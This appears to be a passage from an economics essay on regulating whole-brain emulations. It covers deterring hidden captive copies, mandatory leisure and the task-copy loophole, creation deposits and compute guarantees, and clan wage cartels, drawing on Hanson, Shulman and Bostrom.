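The study partly supports Hanson's argument about captives. Bohemian landlords already had the legal power to compel work, and the results show that they used it more when labour was scarce. The results do not show that scarce labour gives employers such power. Slavery is rare in rich countries today, even though wages there are many times the cost of food and shelter. Hanson's review on Overcoming Bias, *The Future of Slavery*, puts about 0.3 per cent of the world's people in slavery and attributes the decline to strong states, complex jobs and moral censure, among other things. The comparison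 is less reassuring for emulations, because a captive emulation needs only a computer, while human captives need food and space, and neighbours may notice them.

### Caplan's objection

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's at George Mason University, thinks that low wages would not protect emulations either. On Econlib he argued that a large majority would effectively be slaves with little human personality. Most humans would not regard emulations as human, so the law would not protect them. Humans would also choose which brains to copy, and could pick docile ones. An employer could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, record what they achieved, and threaten every later copy with horrible pain for doing worse. Caplan is not especially troubled by this prospect, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

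The testing step matters because an owner who does not know what a slave could produce cannot tell laziness from inability, and this usually protects workers. In Domar's terms, Caplan expects P_s to be at least as high as P_f, in which case slavery pays even at a wage of $10.

Hanson replied that force works for jobs like rowing a galley or picking cotton, where an overseer can see how hard people are working, but works badly for complex jobs, which depend on judgement and motivation. He expects most emulations to have complex jobs. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, he added that he had read dozens of articles on what makes workers productive and found none that favoured robot-like workers or tortured slaves. Bohemian landlords seem to have agreed, since they used serfs for unskilled, easily monitored work and hired people for tasks that needed care. Caplan's best counterexample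 is the Soviet Union's nuclear scientists, who did complex work under coercion, though he agrees that Soviet slave labour was normally unproductive.

Hanson also argued that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first emulations would be well-paid volunteers who expected decent treatment, in a world that already banned slavery. But he conceded that if slavery became legal, copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill every job suited to slaves.

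His appeal to history is shakier. He wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) complained that some statements in the review were wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky describe most labour transactions in human history as coercive, though they count serfdom and other forced labour as well as slavery.

The speed of emulated workers would make them harder for humans to supervise. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that a human owner who checked on typical emulated workers once a day would see them once every three or four years of the workers' time. The owner could appoint emulated overseers, but McCluskey expected these overseers to feel some sympathy for the workers.

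Hanson makes the stronger case about skilled work, at least on the evidence they offer. But low wages protect emulations only if he is right, because a test that worked as well as Caplan expects would make captives profitable at any wage.

### How large a penalty would deter

Suppose an employer hides a captive that works as well as a free emulation. Each subjective year the employer saves the wage w and pays the running cost c, so the gain is w − c, which equals the scarcity rent. If inspectors find the captive with probability p in that year and the employer then pays a penalty F, the expected gain is

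(w − c) − pF

An employer who cares only about money will obey the law when this is negative, which requires

pF > w − c

At a wage of $20 the chance of detection times the penalty must exceed $10. At $100 it must exceed $90.

| Chance of detection per year | Penalty needed at a $20 wage | Penalty needed at a $100 wage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than $20 | more than $180 |
| 10% | more than $100 | more than $900 |
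| 1% | more than $1,000 | more than $9,000 |

A government cannot always make up for poor detection with larger fines, because offenders cannot pay more than they have. If it can seize $500 for each captive, then to deter offenders it must find more than 2 per cent of captives a year when the minimum wage is $20, and more than 18 per cent when it is $100. Prison might deter people who could not pay a larger fine.

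The penalty also has to grow with the number of captives. A flat fine of $1 million per site, with a 10 per cent chance of detection, costs an offender $100,000 a year on average. At a minimum wage of $20, that deters anyone hiding fewer than 10,000 captives, but at a minimum wage of $100, an owner with 1,200 captives would profit from hiding them.

Running captives faster weakens deterrence further if inspectors work at human speed. A captive running at a thousand times human speed saves its owner $10,000 per calendar year at the lower wage or $90,000 at the higher. If the chance of detection is 10 per cent per year, the penalty for each captive would have to exceed $100,000 or $900,000 to deter the owner.

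If Hanson is right that force makes people work badly, owners gain less from captives. A captive 60 per cent as productive as a free worker earns its owner $2 a year at a wage of $20, but $50 at a wage of $100. A modest wage floor might then need only light enforcement, while a high one would still need heavy enforcement.

Abolishing the minimum wage might not remove the incentive to hide workers either. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates that unregulated wages could be up to about four times the cost of hardware, or $40 in this example. At that wage, a fully productive captive would save its owner $30 a year, three times as much as at a $20 wage.

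## Required leisure and working conditions

A government could also regulate how emulations spend their time. Any limit on working hours would have to count hours as the worker experiences them. If the law allowed eight hours of work per calendar day, an emulation running at a thousand times human speed could legally work for 8,000 subjective hours, or 333 days without a break. A rule that at least a third of each worker's subjective time must be leisure would work the same way at every speed.

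### What leisure costs

Leisure uses hardware just as work does, so the price of an hour's work has to cover some leisure too. Write c for the running cost and L for the share of runtime that is leisure. A subjective year's worth of working hours then costs

c ÷ (1 − L)

If a third of runtime is leisure, the cost rises from $10 to $15. The effects below assume the same demand for labour as in the earlier examples.

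| Leisure share | Cost of a year of work | Years of work hired | Minds running | Years of leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | $10 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| one third | $15 | 444,000 | 667,000 | 222,000 |
| one half | $20 | 250,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| two thirds | $30 | 111,000 | 333,000 | 222,000 |

Total leisure peaks when minds work half the time. If they work less than that, each mind has more time off, but the number of minds running falls enough to reduce the total.

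If half of workers' time must be leisure, employers hire as much labour as they would under a $20 minimum wage. The $2.5 million that would have been scarcity rent pays for leisure instead. Because workers receive this benefit as time, a creator or permit holder would find it harder to take from them. But the workers still earn only their running cost and cannot save.

Slowing a mind down does not make an hour of its subjective leisure cheaper, because at a tenth of human speed it pays a tenth of the rent for ten times as long. An employer would gain by slowing workers down during leisure only if the law counted leisure in calendar time. Eight calendar hours off at a thousandth of human speed would give a worker 29 subjective seconds. Hanson expects minds usually to run faster during leisure than at work. At ten times human speed, eight subjective hours off would take 48 minutes and cost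 the same as at human speed.

### Rest that pays for itself

Employers will provide some rest without a law, because tired workers produce less. Let q be a worker's output per hour as a fraction of what it could produce fully rested. A year of fully productive work then costs

c ÷ ((1 − L) × q)

Suppose that running a mind costs $10 a year, and that it works at half its potential if it never rests and at full potential if it has a third of its time off. A fully productive year of work then costs $20 without rest and $15 with it, so employers will choose to give the time off. A law requiring them to give a third of the time off would change nothing. If further rest doesn't improve the mind's work, a law requiring half the time off would raise the cost to $20, and employers would resist it.

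In *The Age of Em*, Hanson forecasts that emulations will work twelve hours per subjective day, which implies that they will spend half their runtime on sleep and leisure. He expects them to be workaholics, but to spend their free time in comfortable and beautiful virtual worlds. If a law cut the working day to eight hours, a year of work would cost $30 instead of $20.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, writes that human productivity varies dramatically with fatigue, distraction and boredom. Among the research he cites is a 1997 field study by Robert Henning and colleagues on how frequent short breaks from computer work affected productivity and well-being at two workplaces. If such breaks raise output, employers would have a reason to allow pauses during the day, but not long holidays. An employer who can store and copy workers could also replace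 a tired worker with a copy saved when rested, which would be cheaper than giving breaks.

### The task-copy loophole

Shulman describes a method in which an employer regularly saves an emulation's state, finds the moment when it was most productive, and starts every task copy from that moment, deleting each one when its job is done. If a job requires background knowledge, one copy learns it first, and the employer starts the others from a new snapshot of that copy. Shulman thinks the method might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

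Hanson calls copies that last no longer than a working day "spurs" and estimates that they would cut costs by a factor of two or three. The formula gives the same saving when the alternative is a worker who spends half or two thirds of its runtime off duty. The main disadvantage of spurs is that what they learn on the job is lost.

Employers could use short-lived copies to get around any rule that applies to each mind separately. Suppose the law requires four hours of leisure after every eight hours of work. A copy that ends after one hour never becomes entitled to any. An employer could let one emulation rest for sixteen hours, make 1,000 copies of it, and have each work for an hour. Leisure would then make up 1.6 per cent of total runtime, and a year of work would cost $10.16.

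Each of those copies would remember sixteen hours of rest and start work refreshed. This may be good enough if the law is meant to prevent exhaustion, but the law fails if it is meant to let minds spend much of their existence on something other than work.

The rule could instead apply to clans. Hanson expects emulations to regard the end of a short-lived copy as something like forgetting part of their own lives, and people who think this way might accept leisure for the clan as a whole. But if a third of the clan's total runtime had to be leisure, 1,000 copies could work for an hour each while one other member took a holiday of 500 subjective hours. The employer would pay the full $15, but none of the 1,000 workers would get any time off.

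A rule that requires leisure in proportion to runtime is harder to evade. Every copy would have to receive half an hour of leisure for each hour it worked after being copied, and no one could end it before it had received that leisure. Task copies would then cost $15 too, so avoiding leisure would no longer save money.

The law would still need to define leisure. Otherwise, an employer might count time that workers spend in an empty virtual room, or practising for their next job, as leisure. Bostrom and Shulman propose that digital minds should have better than neutral experiences for the overwhelming majority of their subjective time, and never have experiences far worse than neutral. That standard might rule out the empty room, but it would permit job practice that the worker enjoyed.

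A runtime rule would also weaken one cause of value erosion. Under the rule, a clan that wanted to spend a third of its time on music would cost no more per hour of work than a clan that wanted no leisure. The second clan might still gain an advantage by training in its free time, and taxes and subsidies favouring eudaemonic agents would have to address that.

### Storage instead of deletion

Bostrom and Shulman recommend that developers of today's most advanced AI systems store the full state of each system when they shut it down, so that someone could revive it later. They suggest spending perhaps 0.1 per cent of the running budget on this. For an emulation that runs all year, that would be one cent.

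Task copies make the standard harder to meet. If employers bought a million years of work each year in one-hour tasks, they would create almost nine billion end states annually, and 0.1 per cent of each copy's running cost would be about a ten-thousandth of a cent. As a fallback, Bostrom and Shulman suggest keeping enough information to reconstruct the end state exactly. An employer could do this by storing the original snapshot once and recording the inputs each copy received.

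A stored worker, unlike a deleted one, might be revived, but it experiences nothing while in storage, and someone would have to pay to run it again. The right to quit also depends on money. Bostrom and Shulman object that current AI training makes no provision for releasing a system that comes to want it. Even with such a provision, an emulation with no savings could leave a bad job only if it had another job or an income that did not depend on work.

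### Why consent does not protect workers

Perhaps the law should let emulations waive their required leisure. Bostrom and Shulman hold that no AI capable of informed consent should be made to work without giving that consent. But their objections to relying on consent for copying also apply to consent to work.

Suppose an employer asks 1,000 scanned lawyers to work without leisure, and 999 refuse. The one who agrees costs $10 per year of work while the others cost $15, so the employer makes a million copies of her. If surveyed, every worker would then say she consents. Nobody has lied to her or threatened her, and each copy may fully understand the terms, but the survey would provide almost no evidence of what lawyers in general would accept.

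An employer could also get workers' consent by editing them to give it. Shulman describes experiments in which a firm trains or alters thousands or millions of copies in different ways, tests them, and uses the best as the template for the next generation. He adds that similar methods could produce workers with trusted motives. A firm could use the same methods to find an edit that makes a worker sincerely want to work without rest, and so agree to it.

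Bostrom and Shulman suggest stricter standards for informed consent and restrictions on some kinds of editing. They also suggest letting earlier saved versions of a mind watch the effects of an edit and then approve or veto it. An earlier version might be a better judge because an edit can remove the wish to undo it. But this veto does not help with the lawyer who was compliant from the start, because her earlier versions would agree too.

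Only a rule that workers cannot waive would deal with her case. Bostrom and Shulman would also override a mind's own approval in extreme cases. They oppose creating minds that would probably lead miserable lives, even if those minds would endorse having been made. But they think designing an AI to have particular motives is not generally wrong. A lawyer who truly loves her work may not be a victim, and compulsory leisure would add $5 to the cost of each year of her work to give her time off she does not want. The stronger argument for the rule is that it protects the other 999 lawyers, who would lose their jobs to her copies if she could waive it.

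### When should a planner restrict work?

In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) ask how a planner maximising total welfare would share out work as machines took over production. In their model, people value consumption and leisure, and differ in productivity. The planner gives everyone the same income but assigns more work to the more productive. As machines produce more, the planner phases out work, starting with those who produce least and enjoy their jobs least, because their time is worth more as leisure than as work.

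The planner restricts work further when people would choose too much of it. This can happen because they compete for status, so that one person's promotion lowers everyone else's standing. They may also misjudge what work does for them, like someone who believes work is essential to his happiness but would be happier with his family. Leaving pay aside, and measuring everything in money, the best subsidy for a unit of work is

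benefit to others + true benefit to the worker − benefit the worker expects

Suppose a year of someone's work costs other people $1 in lost status, and he expects $3 worth of satisfaction from it but gets only $1. The lost status and his $2 shortfall add up to $3, so the planner taxes his work by that amount. If work brought benefits that people overlooked, such as friendship or political stability, the planner would subsidise it.

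The model assumes a fixed human population, so some of its results change when workers can be copied. Copies of one tax lawyer are all equally productive, so the planner could not release the least productive from work first and would give them all the same hours. Korinek and Juelfs also find that income unrelated to work raises wages and improves working conditions, because people who need jobs less supply less labour. But under free copying, employers could replace any worker who left, and wages would fall back to the cost of running a copy.

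In the model, anyone who enjoys a job enough should keep it, however little they produce. So if an employer edited workers to love drudgery, the planner should leave them at work. The model includes a correction for mistaken beliefs about what work brings, but it takes people's tastes as given. Korinek and Juelfs warn that people disagree widely about the social benefits of work, and that imposing one group's view on everyone may reduce welfare. They make this point against compulsory work, but it applies to compulsory leisure too.

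### Do countries undercut one another's standards?

Bostrom and Shulman warn the most ethically concerned countries and firms against adopting rules so burdensome that they can no longer compete, and would prefer countries to act together. Countries acting separately might lower their standards one after another to attract business, which economists call a race to the bottom.

In *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, Davies and Vadlamannati (2013) studied 135 countries over 17 years and found that labor standards in one country tend to fall when standards elsewhere fall. The link was stronger for enforcement than for written law, and strongest among developing countries whose standards were already weak. In a 2011 draft covering 148 countries, they gave larger economies more weight and estimated that a fall of one standard deviation in other countries' standards lowered a country's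 own by 3.8 per cent. Their index measures rights such as joining a union and going on strike, but not minimum wages or working conditions, so the findings are only indirect evidence about working hours.

Later research casts doubt on the race to the bottom. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, objected that earlier studies had mixed cases where competitors' standards fell with cases where they rose. They looked only at countries whose closest export competitors had, on the whole, let union rights deteriorate. In samples of 137 and 144 countries, the estimated effect on these countries' own standards was close to zero. They also found no sign that competition stopped countries from improving their standards. However, they studied competition for exports, while Davies and Vadlamannati studied competition for foreign investment,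 so both findings could be true.

Im and McLaren (2023) considered investment in *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* and found little evidence that globalisation improves or worsens labour rights. Working hours have received less attention, but SciPod, which summarises academic research, reports that a study by Wagner and Raess linked globalisation driven by countries in the Global South to less overwork.

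Emulations might be more exposed to such a race than human workers. In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, a 2023 companion paper, Im and McLaren conclude from a theoretical model that when more countries join the world economy, standards worsen in a country whose competitors closely resemble it. Copying would make workforces very similar, because every country could run the same clans. An employer could also move its workers abroad by sending a file. If one country required a third of runtime as leisure and its neighbour required none, moving would cut the cost of labour from $15 to $10, a saving of 33 per cent. If the first country required only a tenth, its labour would cost $11.11, and moving would save 10 per cent.

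## Guaranteed runtime and compute endowments

An emulation that owned enough computing time to live on could leave a bad job or not work at all. Ways of providing that time differ mainly in who pays when someone makes another copy.

A state could use taxes to guarantee every mind $10 worth of runtime a year. This would extend a basic income to digital minds, but Shulman and Bostrom discuss it mainly to explain why the money would run out. They are more favourable to requiring creators to post a bond. A state could also give each clan of copies a fixed endowment and let its members divide it, much as they might share one vote.

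It would be less expensive to promise only that no mind will be deleted, though it may be stored or run slowly. Bostrom and Shulman add that developers who restrict an AI system for public safety may owe it compensation, and that storing the system would let them pay once the danger had passed. Running a mind slowly saves money if, as Hanson estimates, its running cost falls in proportion to its speed.

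### Why an open-ended guarantee goes bankrupt

Bostrom thinks that a guaranteed income with free copying would go bankrupt even if the economy grew very fast. If the number of copies doubled every day and the economy doubled every month, after 30 days there would be about a billion (2³⁰) times as many claimants but only twice the resources. Each claimant's share would have fallen by a factor of about 500 million.

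Starting rich helps very little. If a state can at first afford R times what it owes, its money runs out after T days, where

2ᵀ = R × 2^(T/30)

A state that could pay a thousand times over would last about 10 days, and one that could pay a million times over would last about 21. Expanding into space would not help for long either. Bostrom points out that even a civilisation spreading in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only as a power of time, while its population could grow exponentially. Between its hundredth and two-hundredth years, its volume would grow eightfold, but a population doubling every year would grow by a factor of about 10³⁰.

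If stored minds could claim runtime, people could create claims far faster than factories could build the hardware to meet them. Factories could not double the supply of hardware every day, but a stored copy needs only storage space.

Even if only running minds could claim the guarantee, it would fail, though more slowly. In the worked example, free copying stops at a million copies because a wage below $10 no longer covers the running cost. If the state pays that cost, creating a copy is worthwhile if it can earn anything. At a wage of $5, employers hire four million copies, whose work is worth $40 million a year, exactly what they cost to run. At a wage of $1, there are 100 million copies. Their work is worth $200 million a year, but they cost $1 billion a year to run, so no tax on that economy could pay for the guarantee.

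Shulman and Bostrom conclude that such population growth would make claims to transfer payments "effectively insatiable". They also argue that if dying young is a great loss to someone who could have lived long, a mind that would otherwise end after a brief job may have an especially strong claim to more time. If employers bought a million years of work in one-hour tasks, each done by a separate copy, giving every copy one more subjective year would cost about $88 billion, compared with $10 million for running the copies while they worked.

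Paying benefits according to need would not protect the humans in the scheme. Shulman and Bostrom note that the money needed to keep a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year, so a state that spent each dollar where it did the most good would give nearly everything to digital minds.

### Deposits that arrive with the copy

A creation deposit avoids this problem by requiring the creator of a new copy to put enough money into a fund, before running the copy, to cover its running cost indefinitely. The treasury then owes the copies nothing, even if a billion are created.

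To find the right size, write D for the deposit, r for the yearly rate of return and c for the running cost. The fund earns rD a year. It can pay the running cost for ever without shrinking if rD = c, which gives

D = c ÷ r

If assets double every T years and returns compound continuously, the annual rate of return is r = ln 2 ÷ T. With monthly doubling, T is 1/12 and r is 8.32, or 832 per cent a year. The deposit is then $10 ÷ 8.32, or about $1.20.

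| Assets double every | Yearly return | Deposit for $10 a year |
|---|---|---|
| month | 832% | $1.20 |
| year | 69% | $14.43 |
| 15 years | 4.6% | $216 |
| 70 years | 1% | $1,010 |

A deposit is therefore cheap during a boom and expensive afterwards, and a mind created during the boom will probably outlive the boom. If growth slows to one doubling every fifteen years while the fund holds $1.20, the money will run out in about 44 days. The law could require a slightly larger deposit and let the surplus grow before the slowdown. A copy made a year before the slowdown would need about $1.25, but a copy made three months before it would need $28. Since nobody would know in advance when growth would slow, a cautious state would have to require much more than $1.20.

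The formula also works only if running a mind always costs $10 a year. If the cost rises at a yearly rate g, the deposit becomes c ÷ (r − g), and if costs rise as fast as assets grow, no deposit is large enough. That could happen if land and energy became scarce, and Shulman and Bostrom expect natural resources to become the limiting factor as digital minds multiply. The fund could hold hardware instead of money, which would protect the mind against higher rents, but it would still have to buy power and replace worn-out machines.

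### Why a deposit acts as a tax on copying

If a copy works for ever, the deposit adds nothing to the cost of its labour, because it pays the running cost that wages would otherwise have to cover. When assets double monthly, $1.20 today is worth the same as $10 a year for ever.

A copy made for a short job also needs a lifetime's funding, and its creator has to recover the money before the job ends. If the job lasts t years, the cost of labour per year of work is

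c ÷ (1 − 2^(−t/T))

If assets double every month, a one-year job costs almost exactly $10. A one-month job costs the equivalent of $20 a year, as it would if the state taxed copies $10 a year or set a cap that doubled the wage. A one-hour job costs the equivalent of more than $10,000 a year, because the creator pays $1.20 for about a tenth of a cent's worth of runtime. If assets double only every fifteen years, even a one-year job costs $221.

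Employers would therefore make few task copies. For short jobs they would hire minds that already had funds. Those minds could accept $5 a year, or $1, since they would not need their wages to cover their running costs. Deposits could protect minds from destitution while pushing some wages below the old subsistence level.

An employer who secretly ran a copy without paying the required deposit would save $1.20 during the boom and $216 after it. If inspectors eventually found one such copy in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $12 during the boom and $2,160 afterwards to deter this. The state would need to search the same private computers as it would to enforce a cap or a minimum wage.

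Creators could also try to get the money back, so the law would have to stop a copy from pledging or signing away its fund. It would also have to stop the fund from returning to the creator when the copy ended, because an employer who could recover $216 by deleting a worker would have a strong reason to do so.

### How copying dilutes a clan's endowment

A clan endowment pays each clan a fixed amount, however many copies it makes. If a thousand clans each receive $1,000 a year, the state pays $1 million a year. A clan with 100 members can give each $10, which pays for a year of running at human speed. If the clan grows to 200, each member gets $5, enough for half a year.

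The members have a reason to let this happen. If one of the 100 copies herself, each share falls to $9.90, but she and her copy together receive $19.80. The other 99 lose ten cents each. Every member has the same incentive, so the clan needs its own limit on copying. A copy made in breach of that limit is as poor as the others, although it had no say in being made.

An endowment held as invested assets can support some growth in a clan's numbers. If the clan grows at a yearly rate g, it needs assets of c ÷ (r − g) per member, the same formula as for rising costs. When assets double monthly, a clan of constant size needs $1.20 per member, and a clan that doubles every two months needs $2.40. A clan that doubles as fast as its assets will run out of money however much it starts with.

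The state would also have to decide when a new clan begins. If every newly scanned person brought a new endowment, people would have a reason to get scanned just to collect it. If an edited copy could found its own clan, the total endowment would again have no limit.

### Running slowly

Slowing minds down makes a guarantee much cheaper per calendar year. At a thousandth of human speed, a mind that costs $10 per subjective year costs one cent per calendar year, and a deposit of about an eighth of a cent would keep it running through a boom. A state could support a billion such minds for $10 million a year. Each subjective year still costs $10, however, because each mind experiences less than nine hours per calendar year. Slowing minds down also doesn't keep a guarantee solvent if copying is unrestricted. If claimants double daily, a thousandfold slowdown postpones bankruptcy by only about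 ten days.

A slow mind has little influence on events. At a thousandth of human speed, it has 44 subjective minutes during a month-long public consultation to read the proposal, talk to others and reply. It cannot do most jobs that involve dealing with faster people, and it can hardly supervise whoever manages its fund.

Running slowly is also less safe. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property keep happening at their usual intervals, but on the timescale of digital minds, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to live a normal lifespan. If fast minds run at a thousand times human speed and have one upheaval every 50 subjective years, a biological human would face one every 18 days, or about 1,600 in an 80-year life. A mind running at a thousandth of human speed would face one every 26 subjective minutes.

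If property is secure, though, a slow mind can become rich. Starting with $1.20 in a fund that doubles monthly and spending one cent a year, it would have about $4,900 after one calendar year, which it would experience as less than nine hours. It could then pay to run faster. A stored mind is a more extreme case. It spends almost nothing and depends entirely on someone else to guard its money and wake it up.

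Guaranteeing that a mind can keep running slowly is therefore useful only to the extent that institutions protect slow minds. Bostrom and Shulman think human security would require extremely stable peace and economic protections, and slow minds would need them even more.

### Universal basic compute

In 2024 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wondered on a podcast whether a similar idea for biological humans, "universal basic compute", might replace universal basic income. Everyone would receive a share of the computing power behind a future model, GPT-7. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Wants AI in the Hands of the People* quotes him as saying that people could use their share, resell it or donate it to cancer research, and would own part of the productivity. TechSpot noted that he gave no further detail.

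Altman had already backed a trial of cash payments, in which 1,000 people received $1,000 a month. Thubron's *$1,000-a-month basic income program launches for workers displaced by AI* reports that they spent more on food and housing and worked only slightly less, but their physical health and long-term finances did not significantly improve. By 2026 Altman believed less in basic income. Weeks's *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* quotes him as preferring collective ownership "in compute or in equities or something else". Hospodářské noviny's *Lidé kvůli AI pracovat nepřestanou, naopak budou ještě víc zaneprázdněni* reports that in July 2026 he was again proposing free access to computing power instead of money. In March, however, Blaze Media's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* had reported his prediction that people would buy intelligence from OpenAI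 like electricity or water.

The more specific proposals of 2026 involve company shares. Prospect's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders that would require AI companies to pay the US government a 50 per cent levy in shares. Mint's *Safety net cue* reports that the AI company Anthropic committed 5 per cent of its shares to a public benefit fund, and that Elon Musk said he intended to give every child in America one share in SpaceX.

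Weeks objects that private schemes of this kind could make people dependent on corporations, and argues that real redistribution needs legislation and progressive taxes. This objection is especially strong for compute because few companies could supply it. Goodman (2026), in *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, cites an estimate that a few very large cloud companies own more than 70 per cent of the world's AI compute.

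Altman's scheme promises a share instead of a fixed amount, so it cannot go bankrupt. About eight billion humans would each get one eight-billionth of the total, and each share would shrink slowly because humans reproduce slowly. If emulations also qualified and their number doubled daily, every share would halve daily.

A guaranteed quantity of compute would protect an emulation from rising rents, because the emulation can run on it directly. A human would have to sell the compute to buy food, and would be poorer if computers became cheap while food did not.

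### Endowed minds and their share of wealth

An endowment can keep a mind running forever and still leave it with almost none of the world's wealth. A fund of $1.20 that pays out everything it earns stays at $1.20. If the economy doubles every month, the fund's share of total wealth falls to about 1/4,000 of what it was within a year.

A larger fund does better. A mind that starts with A dollars, earns the same return as everyone else and never spends more than its running cost eventually keeps this fraction of its original share:

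1 − D ÷ A

With $2.40 it keeps half, and with $12 it keeps 90 per cent, but only if it lives at subsistence while its fund multiplies. If it spends half its returns on music instead, its fund doubles every two months and is 64 times larger after a year, while the economy is 4,096 times larger. The mind is much richer, but its share of the economy has fallen to one sixty-fourth of what it was. Minds that reinvest everything will own a growing proportion of the hardware and can use it to run more copies like themselves, even if each copy starts with a full deposit.

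With a guaranteed endowment, Bostrom's eudaemonic agents could survive but still lose out. He allows that strictly enforced property rights might limit their loss to resources they never owned, though he doubts that such rights could hold off more productive agents forever. Even with perfect enforcement, an endowment gives the eudaemonic agents no claim to land or energy that nobody owns yet, and Bostrom expects more efficient competitors to reach most of those resources first.

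Bostrom and Shulman suggest reserving shares of resources in advance. They think there is a plausible case for giving everybody at least one quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, and a weaker case for leaving existing humanity in control of a significant fraction, such as 10 per cent. The smaller guarantee would take only 0.0008 per cent of the total for eight billion people. It would stay that small only if copies did not each count as a new person, because 17 doublings of the population would use up everything.

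## Cartels, guilds and clans that restrict their own supply

Emulations might keep their wages up by refusing to make more copies of themselves, which would require neither a law nor a treasury. A clan could do this most easily if it controlled every stored scan of its founder, because nobody else could then create new members. Its wages would depend on how easily employers could hire someone else.

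### The best wage for one clan

Write c for the running cost, w for the wage and N for the number of members at work. The clan's scarcity rent is (w − c)N. Let e be the elasticity of demand for this clan's work, so that raising its wage by 1 per cent costs it about e per cent of its jobs. A 1 per cent rise then brings in 1 per cent of w for each member who stays in work, and loses the surplus w − c on e per cent of the members. The rent is largest when the gain equals the loss:

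w = e(w − c)

which gives

w = c × e/(e − 1)

Suppose employers would hire a million members at $10.

| Elasticity of demand for the clan | Best wage | Members at work | Total scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $20 | 250,000 | $2.5 million |
| 3 | $15 | 296,000 | $1.5 million |
| 5 | $12.50 | 328,000 | $0.8 million |
| 10 | $11.11 | 349,000 | $0.4 million |

A clan that supplied all the labour in the worked example would face an elasticity of 2 and would charge $20. A clan facing an elasticity of 10 would have to give up almost two thirds of its jobs to earn an extra $1.11 per member.

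The elasticity is likely to be high, because other clans can learn the same trade. If the next best clan is a fraction q as productive and copies itself freely at running cost c, employers will pay the first clan no more than c ÷ q, however few copies it runs. When c is $10, that limit is $11.11 if the rival is 90 per cent as productive and $10 if it is equally productive.

### Shulman's case for self-restraint

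A clan can charge a higher wage if it becomes better than its rivals, but training costs money. Shulman argues that whoever pays for the training needs some way to stop the trained mind from copying itself as much as it can, because otherwise its wage would fall to subsistence and the investor would recover little of the cost.

Suppose a clan borrows $1 million to make its tax lawyers 20 per cent more productive than anyone else's. Employers will pay up to $12 a year for each copy, because a rival costs $10 a year and does five sixths as much work. If the clan stops at about 833,000 copies, it can charge $12 and earn $1.67 million a year above running costs, enough to repay the loan in just over seven months, ignoring interest. But another copy would still earn nearly $2 more than it costs to run, so members who cared only about themselves would keep copying until there were 1.2 million copies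 and the wage had fallen to $10. That wage only covers running costs, so the clan couldn't repay the loan.

Software companies face a similar problem and rely on patents and copyright. Shulman thinks these might help but would raise great ethical and practical difficulties. Piracy would also be unusually tempting, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than any program does now.

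His alternative is a superorganism, a group of related copies whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. Such a clan could stop copying at the most profitable number without needing a court to enforce the limit. It would test its copies for loyalty, then end each one after a limited time, before experience could change its values, and start a fresh copy from the same saved state.

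Shulman does not think people would need unusual values to accept being replaced by copies of themselves. Someone who believes that psychological continuity is enough for survival might not mind being replaced by a copy saved the night before, and someone devoted to a cause might accept replacement to advance it. Even a founder who cared only about her own descendants would have a reason to make them loyal to one another. If she cares equally about two copies, she will usually achieve more of what she wants if each cares about the other as much as about itself.

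### Hanson's reply

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that shared values are hard to maintain and less useful than Shulman supposes. Organisms and human organisations enforce much more loyalty within a single body or firm than across a species or nation. Minds that adapt to different circumstances tend to develop different values, and finding and correcting the differences takes effort. Even people who agree completely about their aims can coordinate badly.

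He also thought that constantly restarting one saved mind would slow innovation. Copies that had adapted to different jobs might be impossible to merge, so what each had learned would be lost. The one mind that was best on average could be much worse at each job than a specialist. Evolution has already made people fairly good team members, and selecting them further for loyalty could make them less mentally agile.

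Hanson proposes property and contract instead. Before being copied, a person can agree to the terms on which the copy will live, including that its life ends when it can no longer pay. Clans would need property rights anyway to protect themselves against theft and enslavement by other clans, and he expects that applying the same rights within a clan would cost little more.

A contract could also limit copying, for instance by requiring any member who copied herself to pay the clan the new copy's surplus. But courts would have to enforce the contract, and Shulman's superorganism was meant to work without them. Bostrom and Shulman later suggested that the law might have to restrict minds from selling the valuable intellectual property they embody, to preserve the incentive to train them. A tax lawyer who sold one copy of herself to a competitor could end the clan's monopoly. Bostrom and Shulman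 also warn that a single act of piracy could put a whole state's wealth at risk.

Hanson's objections are strongest against superorganisms that span a civilisation. Holding up wages in one trade takes much less coordination, and he concedes that some is likely in a note added to his post. He expects all the workers in some range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained emulation, and to coordinate a bit better because they share its values. It is less clear whether they could coordinate well enough to refrain from making a profitable copy. Even if they could, competition from the next best clan would still limit their wages.

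### Agreements between clans

Clans could remove that ceiling by agreeing among themselves. Suppose n equally good clans agree to run 250,000 copies in total, charge $20, and split the scarcity rent equally. Any clan could break the agreement by charging $19.99 and instantly making enough copies of itself to fill every job. Suppose the others respond by copying freely, which permanently lowers the wage to $10.

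Call the time they take to notice and respond one round, and write R for the total rent per round. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a dollar that arrives one round later. A clan that keeps the agreement receives

(R ÷ n) × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = R ÷ (n(1 − δ))

while a clan that breaks it receives almost R, once. Keeping the agreement pays if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n

Levenstein and Suslow's survey *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) uses the same comparison to explain why cartels become harder to sustain as they add members. Two clans will cooperate if each values a dollar in the next round at 50 cents or more today. For a thousand clans, the threshold is 99.9 cents.

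Shorter rounds raise the discount factor, because a dollar delayed by τ years is worth 2^(−τ/T) today if invested money doubles every T years. A given number of clans can therefore cooperate only if they catch cheats quickly enough.

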